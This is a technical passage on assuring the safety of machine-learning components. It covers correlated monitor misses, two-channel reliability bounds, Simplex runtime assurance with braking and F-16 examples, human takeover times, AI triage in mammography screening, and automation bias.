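| A network trained by another company on other images | Training images and labels | Camera, weather, misleading runway markings |
| A limit on how far the position can move between images | Physical law, with no learning | An error that stays steady or grows slowly |
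| Comparison with GPS | Sensor and method of measurement | Wrong runway coordinates in a shared database |
| Proof that the monitor's calculation is correct | Covers all inputs in the stated range | A wrong specification or wrong data from the camera |

Comparison with GPS seems the best way to close the gap, since neither haze nor a misleading taxiway affects a satellite signal. GPS has other weaknesses, such as jamming, but these have little to do with what makes a runway hard to see. The limit on movement takes little computation and would catch a sudden jump of 184 metres between two images, but it would miss a detector that follows the wrong runway throughout the descent.

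Bloomfield and Rushby point out a similar problem in self-driving cars. Some designs add a safety system that checks each planned manoeuvre against the car's internal map of nearby objects. If the perception system fails to detect a pedestrian, the map won't include them, and both the planner and the safety system will treat the road as clear. Giving the safety system its own sensors would help. It could also use a simpler map that puts a generous box around every object and doesn't distinguish cyclists from pedestrians.

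Separate sensors are of limited use if the software that combines them is poor. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), but the software combining their readings was a single point of failure. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never determined where she was heading.

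People can also serve as a second check, though a reviewer who sees the machine's answer first is no longer independent of it.

### Measuring joint misses

What two checks have in common can suggest where they may fail together, but only a test can measure how often they do. The test has to use errors the component itself made, not invented errors or another model's.

Ghanem proposes a simple ratio for a component and its checker:

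$$\rho = \frac{\text{miss rate on the component's own errors}}{\text{miss rate on errors from an independent source}}$$

A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If a monitor misses 5% of planted errors but 20% of the detector's own errors, the ratio is 4, and using the 5% figure in the product rule would understate the residual hazard by a factor of four. The two sets of errors need to be otherwise comparable, because if the planted errors were larger and so easier to catch, the ratio would be high even without a shared weakness.

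To compare two checks, the tester runs both on every error and counts the errors that both miss. Suppose the detector makes 1,000 errors, each check misses 100, and 40 of those are missed by both. If the checks failed independently, they would both miss about 10. The second check therefore misses 40% of the errors that get past the first. The safety argument should use this figure because it is measured directly and doesn't assume independence.

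About 232 of the runway detector's test images contained errors that all three monitors missed. To show with 95% confidence that a new check's miss rate on these images is below 9.5%, the check could miss no more than about 14 of them. The actual limit would have to be lower, because the images come from only 79 runways and are not independent.

Han's method for estimating correlation runs the same check several times on each error, which suits language models because their verdicts can vary from run to run. Two verdicts per error are enough to estimate the correlation, but finding the ceiling takes many more. In a simulation with five verdicts per error, Han could hardly distinguish errors that a check always accepts from errors it accepts 97% of the time. With 50 verdicts, the difference was clear. A fixed runway monitor always gives the same verdict on the same image, so its developer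 has to compare different checks instead.

Direct measurement becomes impractical for very strict targets. If two checks each miss 1 error in 1,000 and fail independently, both will miss 1 in 1,000,000. Confirming this would take about three million of the component's errors without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical systems require. Bloomfield and Rushby take the same view of perception systems, although they think tests can support modest confidence that checks are independent and sometimes show that they are not.

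### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

One arrangement justifies multiplying two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a system with two channels, either of which can put it into a safe state. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is so simple that engineers can reasonably claim it has no faults, though they can't be certain.

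The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when it was needed. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor. Nobody could credibly claim that the large program was free of faults, but such a claim was conceivable for the simple system.

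Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a given demand (an occasion when the system has to act), and $p_B$ the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If B is perfect, the system never fails, whatever A does.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that B fails every time A fails.
3. The system can therefore fail only if B is imperfect and A fails on this demand.
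4. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B and doesn't depend on the demand. If $p_A$ is already known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails this time.

The two probabilities therefore multiply:

$$\Pr(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

Step 4 would not work with two ordinary channels, because a failure of one would suggest that the demand was difficult, which would make a failure of the other more likely. Here the difficulty doesn't matter, because a perfect channel handles difficult demands too.

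In practice, nobody knows $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and an assessor's estimates of them may be linked. For example, a failure of A during testing might suggest that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability $C$ for faults common to both, and assume that any such fault makes the system fail every time:

$$\Pr(\text{system fails}) \le C + P_A \times P_B$$

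$P_A$ and $P_B$ are now the assessor's estimates. Littlewood and Rushby think statistical testing can support values of $P_A$ down to about 1 in 10,000. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious figure for $C$, similar to the limit that British nuclear assessors place on claims about common-cause failure. If $P_A$ is 1 in 1,000 and $P_B$ is 1 in 100, the bound is 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from $C$, so further work on channel B could at best halve the total.

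$P_B$ expresses confidence in a design, not how often that design fails. If channel B has a fault, every copy of it has the same fault. A 1% chance of imperfection is therefore a 1% chance that the whole fleet has much less protection than its operators think. A single failure of B in testing disproves the claim that it is perfect, and the engineers then have to replace the channel. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later developed a version of the argument for a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*.

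A learned model is a poor candidate for channel B because nobody could credibly claim that it never fails. The monitor that compares the corners with the runway's known shape doesn't qualify either. Its calculation is conventional, but it is known to be imperfect because some wrong positions fit the shape perfectly. Conventional navigation equipment is a better candidate when a drone must stay within a fixed block of airspace. Bloomfield and Rushby note that this equipment can detect when the drone is about to leave the block and steer it back, without any learned perception.

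The landing camera's freeze check could also qualify. In the earlier example, the image froze on 1 approach in 10,000, and the target for misleading guidance from a frozen image was 1 in 1,000,000. With $C$ at 1 in 100,000, the claim fails however good the check is. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of $C$ as low as 1 in 10,000,000 plausible for common causes alone. At that value, the developer would need to be about 99.1% confident that the freeze check is perfect.

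Perfection here means that the check prevents the hazard, not just that the code matches its specification. The freeze check, for example, accepts a fault that repeats each image only once. If the resulting delay can mislead the crew, the check is imperfect, even with a proof that the code implements the rule exactly.

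## Switching automatically to a fallback

When a monitor rejects an output and there is no time to ask a person, the system has to switch to a fallback by itself. This is called runtime assurance. A common form pairs a complex controller with a simple one, much as Sizewell B pairs its two shutdown systems.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to test new controllers and install updates without endangering the equipment, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has three parts:

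- The advanced controller performs well, but nobody can verify it. It may be a neural network or depend on one.
- The simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it can keep the system safe from a known set of states.
- The decision module chooses which of the two is in control.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can no longer stop in time.

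In each control cycle, the decision module takes three steps:

1. It predicts the state that the system would reach by following the advanced controller's command for one more cycle.
2. It checks whether that state is in the recoverable region.
3. If so, it passes the command on. If not, it gives control to the simple controller.

A system that starts in the recoverable region therefore stays there, however bad the advanced controller's commands are. The simple controller can always take over, because the current state passed the check one cycle earlier. Developers can also retrain the advanced controller without repeating this proof.

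The proof assumes that the decision module knows the system's true state and can predict its motion. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) likewise notes that the safety of filters on spacecraft commands depends in practice on the accuracy of the model, the sampling and the state estimate.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is driving straight towards a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, and the simple controller can only brake, with deceleration $a$. The car can stop in time if its distance $d$ from the obstacle satisfies

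$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a deceleration of 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 10 metres at 10 m/s, 40 metres at 20 m/s and 90 metres at 30 m/s. A car travelling at 20 m/s is therefore in the recoverable region at 100 metres from the obstacle, but not at 30 metres. If it starts braking at 30 metres, it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

Real systems also need time to react. Suppose detecting the problem takes 0.3 seconds, deciding takes 0.1 and building up brake pressure takes 0.2. The car covers 12 metres in those 0.6 seconds, so the problem must arise at least 52 metres from the obstacle. If the faulty advanced controller can also accelerate the car at 3 m/s² during the delay, the distance rises to about 60 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to allow for delays, which is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on how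 fast the state can change and how long one time step lasts.

Few systems have a recoverable region that a one-line formula can describe. Designers can calculate the region in advance, or the decision module can simulate the fallback from the predicted state in every cycle. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation works better for complicated systems and changing surroundings, but that long predictions are more sensitive to noise.

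### The timing condition

The same requirement can be written in terms of time:

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{fallback}} < T_{\text{hazard}}$$

$T_{\text{hazard}}$ is the time from the error to the harm if nothing intervenes. The fallback must take effect at least $T_{\text{fallback}}$ before the harm. At a steady 20 m/s, a car 100 metres from an obstacle would hit it in 5 seconds. Braking must begin at least 2 seconds before that, which leaves 3 seconds for detection, decision and brake delay.

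A monitor can be very accurate and still fail this condition. Suppose a monitor detects 99% of missed obstacles but always takes 4 seconds to do so. Its miss rate would be 1% in a test that ignores timing, but on the road the car would have only 20 metres left when braking began and would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s. A monitor that detects only 80% of missed obstacles, but within a second, would prevent 80% of these collisions.

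Slow alarms are common in robotics. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that monitors that use large models to reason about a scene run only about once a second, which limits their use against fast collisions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compared when monitors raised the alarm with when the robot's failure began. An existing monitor, SAFE-MLP, was late on average in three of four settings, in one of them by 27% of the length of the run. The paper's own monitor raised the alarm slightly before the failure began in every setting. However, a language model, GPT-5.2, marked when each failure began, so the comparison depends on the accuracy of its labels.

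An early alarm is also useless if the robot has no effective response. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the full state of simulated robot runs at regular intervals, then restarted the runs from those points to test two responses, each between 4 and 16 times. The robot either carried on as before or made a fixed recovery move, in which it paused, sometimes put down what it was holding, and pulled its arm back. The researchers counted a failed run as recoverable if, at some saved point, a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

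In one main setting, 66 runs had failed. Carrying on or making the recovery move would have been enough in 34 of them, including 14 where carrying on would have been enough. In the other 32, neither response met the criterion at any saved point, so even a perfect monitor could not have picked a point where one did. In some other settings the recovery move made success less likely, so developers have to test the monitor and the response together.

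### Choosing a response

Switching to a completely different controller is only one of the possible responses to a low-confidence output.

| Response | Suitable for | Unsuitable when |
|---|---|---|
| Use another sensor | Problems that affect one sensor, such as glare in a camera | Both sensors depend on the same wrong map or fail in the same weather |
| Repeat the measurement | Brief disturbances, such as one blurred image | The error persists or there is no time to wait |
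| Widen the safety margin | Uncertainty of known size, such as a less precise distance | The component has missed the object altogether |
| Reduce function | Conditions that a lower speed or simpler task can offset, such as heavy rain | Reduced performance is itself dangerous, such as driving very slowly on a motorway |
| Stop | Obstacles near trains, cars and robot arms | The system cannot stop or would stop in a dangerous place |
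| Go around or circle | Doubtful position during a landing approach | The aircraft is too low, short of fuel or has traffic above it |

Some systems combine a mild response with a strict one. When Valentin and colleagues calculate an aircraft's position from the runway corners, they give less weight to corners with a high predicted uncertainty, such as blurred ones. Their monitor rejects the whole set only if the corners do not fit the runway's shape.

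The right response can change within seconds. Suppose the landing camera steers the aircraft itself on a 3-degree descent at 70 m/s, so the aircraft loses about 3.7 metres of height per second, and it sinks another 15 metres after starting a go-around. At a height of 60 metres it has 12 seconds before it must start the go-around, which is enough to take more images and compare the position with GPS. At 20 metres it has 1.4 seconds. The rule that rejects a position after three mismatched images takes 0.3 seconds, which is fast enough at both heights, but a 2-second wait for a clearer image would be too long at 20 metres.

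### Tests on aircraft and spacecraft

In September 2024, the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested a form of runtime assurance on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe the system, Guardrails, which mixes the pilot's command with that of a fallback instead of switching abruptly:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{fallback}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

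The fallback is a level 180-degree turn. Guardrails repeatedly predicts the path of this turn and calculates $h$, roughly the smallest safety margin along it. When the aircraft is far from any limit, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. When the margin reaches zero, $\lambda$ is 1 and the fallback has full control. The constant $\beta$ determines how gradually control passes from one to the other.

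The tests covered 14 scenarios over five flights, with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. The guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of a restricted area. When the pilot demanded far more than the 4 g limit, the measured load exceeded it by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's actuators behaved in more complex ways than in the model. Singletary and colleagues counted all 14 scenarios as successes.

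Even if the scenarios were independent, 14 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19% at 95% confidence. The tests are better evidence that the method works on a real aircraft despite a simplified model. They provide little evidence about perception errors, since the system took its position and speed from the aircraft's own instruments. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports an earlier simulation of the same aircraft with a neural network as the pilot. The filter prevented violations once the researchers had tuned its parameters.

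A fallback can also act too early. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16s uses a single manoeuvre, a roll to level wings and a 5 g pull-up. It predicts the path the aircraft would take during this manoeuvre, and flies the manoeuvre if that path comes too close to the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which pilots flew at the ground from various angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from this that pilots would not consider an intervention a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

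Spacecraft often have more time but much weaker controls. Hobbs and colleagues simulated a 50 kg spacecraft with a maximum thrust of 0.5 newtons near another spacecraft. Ignoring orbital effects, it would need 100 seconds and 50 metres to stop from 1 m/s. Its fallback was to enter an orbit that would keep it a safe distance from the other spacecraft without further thrust. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a later US Air Force Research Laboratory programme that combined runtime assurance with learned control of several satellites. The researchers built a prototype interface for human operators but left a detailed analysis of its effectiveness to future work.

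### Faults that disable the fallback

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) lists three claims that a safety argument for such a design has to support: the monitor hands over control before the system becomes unsafe, the conventional controller can prevent harm from that point, and neither the AI nor the monitor can make that controller fail.

The third claim is false if both controllers depend on the same perception. Suppose the camera overestimates the distance to the obstacle by 15 metres. The decision module reacts when the obstacle appears to be 52 metres away but is really 37 metres away. After the 0.6-second delay only 25 metres remain, and the car hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 15 metres, they can add 15 metres to the margin. If the camera misses the obstacle entirely, no margin helps, because the fallback won't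 brake for an obstacle that the camera hasn't detected.

The usual remedy is independent sensing. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a design that uses a conventional lidar algorithm to check a car's learned perception. Under stated conditions, the algorithm is certain to detect any obstacle at distance $x$ whose height is at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. At long range, the guarantee therefore covers only tall objects, which limits the car's safe speed. That limit also depends on the car's brakes and delay. In one example, it is 70 km/h for an object covered out to 50 metres and 41 km/h for a lower object covered only out to 20 metres.

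The original design could respond only with a full stop, even if the car could have steered around the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues instead send the violated safety limits to the ML planner and ask for a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the check and otherwise uses the verified fallback. Replanning takes time, so the request has to come early enough that the car can still stop.

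They also let the safety system use the learned lane detector, which traditional safety designs would not allow. They argue that lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's outputs. But both use the same sensor inputs, so heavy rain could still make them fail together.

Shared computers can cause the same problem as shared sensors. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that this protection is lost if an operating-system fault crashes the simple controller or the decision module. Running them on separate hardware removes this weakness. *Physical AI* (2026) also identifies shared timing faults as a problem and recommends testing safeguards both individually and together.

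### Frequent switching

Near the edge of the recoverable region, the two controllers can alternate rapidly. The ML planner accelerates, the fallback brakes, the decision module returns control, and the planner accelerates again. This wears out equipment, and on a busy road repeated braking could cause a rear-end collision.

Designers can prevent this by setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. The fallback might take over when the car's distance from an obstacle exceeds its stopping distance by less than 12 metres, and return control only after that margin has stayed above 30 metres for five seconds. The delay reduces availability, but the car remains in the recoverable region throughout. Auto GCAS uses a version of this rule, continuing its manoeuvre until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground.

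Blending the two commands, as Guardrails does, avoids abrupt changes. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes a similar weighting for learned controllers. But blending did not fully remove the problem in the F-16 tests. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as $\lambda$ rose and fell. A blend also needs its own safety proof, because averaging a command to steer left around an obstacle with a command to steer right can send the vehicle straight into it.

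Frequent activation also gives the fallback more opportunities to fail. Winther and Fredriksen argue that where an independent safety function already exists, unexpected AI behaviour is mainly a reliability problem, because it triggers that function instead of causing harm. This holds only if activations stay rare. Suppose a safety function fails 1 in 1,000 times it is triggered. It would fail about once in 1,000 years if the old controller triggers it once a year, but about once in 19 years if a new ML controller triggers it every week. Winther and Fredriksen's design reduces these activations by keeping the old controller and using a monitor to switch to it before the safety function has to act.

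### Systems without a safe state

An aircraft in flight can only move to a less dangerous state, such as circling, and its fuel limits how long it can stay there. A car that stops in a tunnel or a fast lane may cause another accident. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that can safely put down the mug it is carrying only if a suitable surface is within reach.

The fallback therefore has its own operating conditions, and designers have to check that these conditions cover the situations where the ML component may fail. Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. These exclusions make sense for a fighter, but they mean that Auto GCAS could not serve as the fallback for a landing camera.

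Two hazards can also require opposite responses. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft might climb into forbidden airspace to avoid the ground. A single system that considers both dangers together may find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

For some components, no simple controller can do the job. If a monitor rejects a network's reading of a medical scan, the system has to pass the scan to a doctor, because neither reporting a tumour nor reporting no tumour is a safe default.

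## Handing uncertain cases to people

When a system hands an uncertain case to a person, that person may take over at once, review the case later, or answer a question from a remote office while the system waits. A doctor can take an hour over a scan that the system couldn't classify, but a driver whose car cannot handle the road ahead may have only a few seconds. A safety argument that relies on people therefore needs evidence about the specific arrangement the system uses.

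### Taking over at once

Takeover time runs from the warning, or from the hazardous event if there is no warning, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all in driving simulators. The mean takeover times from the experiments averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

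Many of the studies compared two conditions directly:

| Condition | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Warning by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | −1.41 s |

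The figures for closed eyes, traffic and type of warning come from five or fewer studies each. The effect of practice matters for a safety argument because a driver who gets a first takeover request after months of smooth driving resembles the participants on their first takeover, not their second.

Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that collisions come from these outliers, and that the meta-analysis measured how fast drivers took over but not how well.

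Suppose takeover times follow a typical lognormal distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a mean of 2.8 seconds. A car travelling at 20 m/s warns its driver 7 seconds before it would hit an obstacle. Braking at 5 m/s² has to begin 2 seconds before that point, so the driver has 5 seconds to take over. About 8% of drivers would need longer and would hit the obstacle unless they steered around it. A strict target therefore requires an automatic fallback for drivers who respond late or not at all.

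Many experiments give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over control of the car. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite evidence that this may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers. They propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer for the manoeuvre itself. In the studies that recommended a total time, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average and the buffer was 6 seconds. If the warning comes much earlier, drivers may see no danger and dismiss the request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues also note that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

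These figures do not apply directly to pilots, who have different training and tasks, but they suggest which handovers are plausible. In the earlier landing example, an aircraft at a height of 20 metres had only 1.4 seconds before it had to start a go-around, so a handover there would need a pilot who was already following the approach closely.

### Deciding which cases a person reviews

When there is more time, the system can handle some cases itself and pass others to a specialist. Passing on the cases where the system has low confidence helps only if the specialist does better on them. If an AI system is wrong on 30% of blurred scans and doctors are wrong on 35%, sending blurred scans to doctors adds errors.

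CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research, was an early attempt to learn from data when to defer to a clinician. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that the system needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. CoDoC uses these to estimate the scores at which the AI is more accurate than clinicians. It typically accepts the AI's answer when the score is very low or very high, and defers to a clinician in between.

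On a set of UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual clinical workflow without missing more cancers. In simulations, clinicians using it had to read two thirds fewer cases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging* describes a later system for grading liver scarring that reduced the need for a radiologist by 74% to 92%.

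CoDoC's results came entirely from historic records. The clinicians had given their opinions during ordinary work, with easy and difficult cases mixed together. In deployment, they would see mostly difficult cases and would know that the AI had been unsure. Their accuracy could rise or fall as a result, and the historic records cannot show which.

### A trial with 105,934 women

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested triage on real patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned women in the national breast-screening programme to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

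Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to switch on these marks only at the end of their reading. If the system produced no score, the examination received the standard reading. A radiologist always decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

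Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines them with the detection and workload figures from 2025.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
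| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They were the trial's main outcome because a system could detect more cancers overall and still miss dangerous ones. The researchers decided in advance that the rate with AI must be no more than 20% higher than the rate without it. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its criterion but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

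This is strong evidence for the whole arrangement of AI and radiologists, but not for letting the AI decide alone. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whose examinations the AI placed in its highest-risk category, roughly the top 1%. Recalling all of them would have increased false positives.

The result may also depend on the trial's setting. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' screening experience, and the trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, notes that no other randomised trial has shown an increase in cancer detection. A hospital with a different system would need its own data.

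### When the AI's advice is wrong

People tend to accept automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

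| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how much worse participants did than they would have with no suggestion. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than in real systems, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how often they would in a clinic.

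Training may not solve the problem. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The experiment had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course reduced the effect.

A reviewer's skill may also decline with disuse. At four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI detector and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same six months could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, a safety case cannot assume that people will perform as well when the AI fails as they did before they started using it.

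### Do 80% and 70% leave only 6%?

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect AI can still make a laboratory safer. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%, Radpour calculates that together they miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. The general formula is

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = \Pr(\text{AI misses}) \times \Pr(\text{person misses} \mid \text{AI misses})$$

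As with any two checks, the 6% is right only if the AI's misses are independent of the person's. If the AI missed everything the person missed, together they would miss 20%, the same as the person alone.

An eye-tracking study in Sánchez's review measured the formula's second factor in breast screening. Ten British readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI had missed, they typically found 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The absence of a prompt seems to have reassured them.

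The table applies these rates to an AI that misses 30% of hazards:

| Assumption | Person's miss rate on hazards the AI missed | Share of hazards both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 20% | 6% |
| Readers working alone | 29% | 8.7% |
| Readers with AI prompts | 61% | 18.3% |
| AI misses everything the person misses | 67% | 20% |

Almost all of the promised gain disappears when the calculation uses the readers' miss rate under AI prompts. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so 18.3% indicates a risk but does not predict what would happen in laboratories. The calculation also assumes that people act on every correct warning. Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on this and that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, but expects an advisory AI's errors to remain largely uncorrelated with lapses of human attention. The eye-tracking results are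 evidence against that expectation.

In MASAI, by contrast, AI support raised sensitivity overall. One possible reason is that the radiologists looked at each image before they saw the AI's marks, although they already knew the risk score. The trial did not test the effect of this viewing order separately.

### Remote answers and reviewer capacity

A remote assistant usually answers a question instead of taking the controls. For example, a driverless car stops behind a parked lorry and sends its camera images to the assistant, who says whether it may cross the solid line. The takeover studies do not apply to remote assistants because their participants were sitting in the car. If the car has stopped somewhere safe, a slow answer delays the journey without adding danger, but waiting in a tunnel or at a railway crossing is hazardous.

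The number of assistants needed depends on how many questions arrive and how long each takes:

$$\text{reviewers fully occupied} = \frac{\text{cases per hour} \times \text{minutes per case}}{60}$$

Suppose a fleet sends 120 questions an hour and each takes two minutes to answer on average. That is 240 minutes of work per hour, enough to fully occupy four people. Four would not be enough in practice, because questions arrive irregularly and the four would have no spare time to clear a backlog. With five people, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 1.1 minutes, assuming random arrivals and exponentially distributed answer times. With six, the average wait falls to about 17 seconds.

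Now suppose the traffic lights fail across a district, and the cars send 360 questions an hour. Answering them all would take 12 people, but the five on duty can answer only 150 an hour, so the backlog grows by 210 an hour. After one hour, a new question waits about 84 minutes for an answer. Even if the lights then come back on and the rate returns to 120 an hour, the five assistants need another seven hours to clear the backlog. A shared cause can therefore overload the assistants as well as make many cars uncertain at once, as has happened with a real fleet.

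Staffing also determines which confidence threshold is best. In the next example, five assistants are on duty, and each answer with confidence below the threshold prompts a question to one of them. Assistants miss 10% of the errors they review when they have two minutes per question, and half when they have only one minute.

| Threshold for asking | Errors the cars do not ask about | Questions per hour | Assistants fully occupied at two minutes each | Errors that remain with five assistants |
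|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | 300 | 10 | 50.5% |
| Medium | 4% | 120 | 4 | 13.6% |
| Loose | 10% | 48 | 1.6 | 19.0% |

With five assistants, the medium threshold is much safer than the strict one. Under the strict threshold, the cars ask for help with 99% of their errors, but the assistants have only one minute per question, so they miss half of those errors. With 12 assistants, the strict threshold would be best, leaving 10.9% of errors. An engineer cannot predict these outcomes without knowing the staffing. In the cost rule for escalation, a queue raises the cost of escalating, and rushed reviews raise the share of errors that do harm despite escalation.

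The calculation must include all the work that a flag creates. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, did this for Norway's breast-screening programme, which screened about 247,000 women in 2024. At one minute per reading, reading every examination twice took 6.5 person-years, or 9% of the breast centre radiologists' working time. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save about 3.3 person-years. But assessing each recalled woman takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take 4.6 person-years, more than the AI would save. In the MASAI trial, the recall rate rose only from 1.9% to 2.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

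### What a reviewer needs

Besides enough time, a reviewer needs information that did not come from the model. In the AI group of the MASAI trial, 15% of recalls were due to symptoms the women reported, which Transpara could not detect in the images. A pilot can compare the position estimated from the camera with GPS or look out of the window. A remote assistant who receives only the car's list of detected objects cannot notice a pedestrian that the detector missed, so the car should send the images too.

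Some outputs are also easier to check than others. A radiologist can inspect a marked area in seconds, but Sánchez suggests that checking a complete diagnosis may take almost as much reasoning as making one. That would help explain why physicians in a trial of difficult cases scored only slightly higher with GPT-4 (76%) than without it (74%), although the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may not have been able to tell when the model was right.

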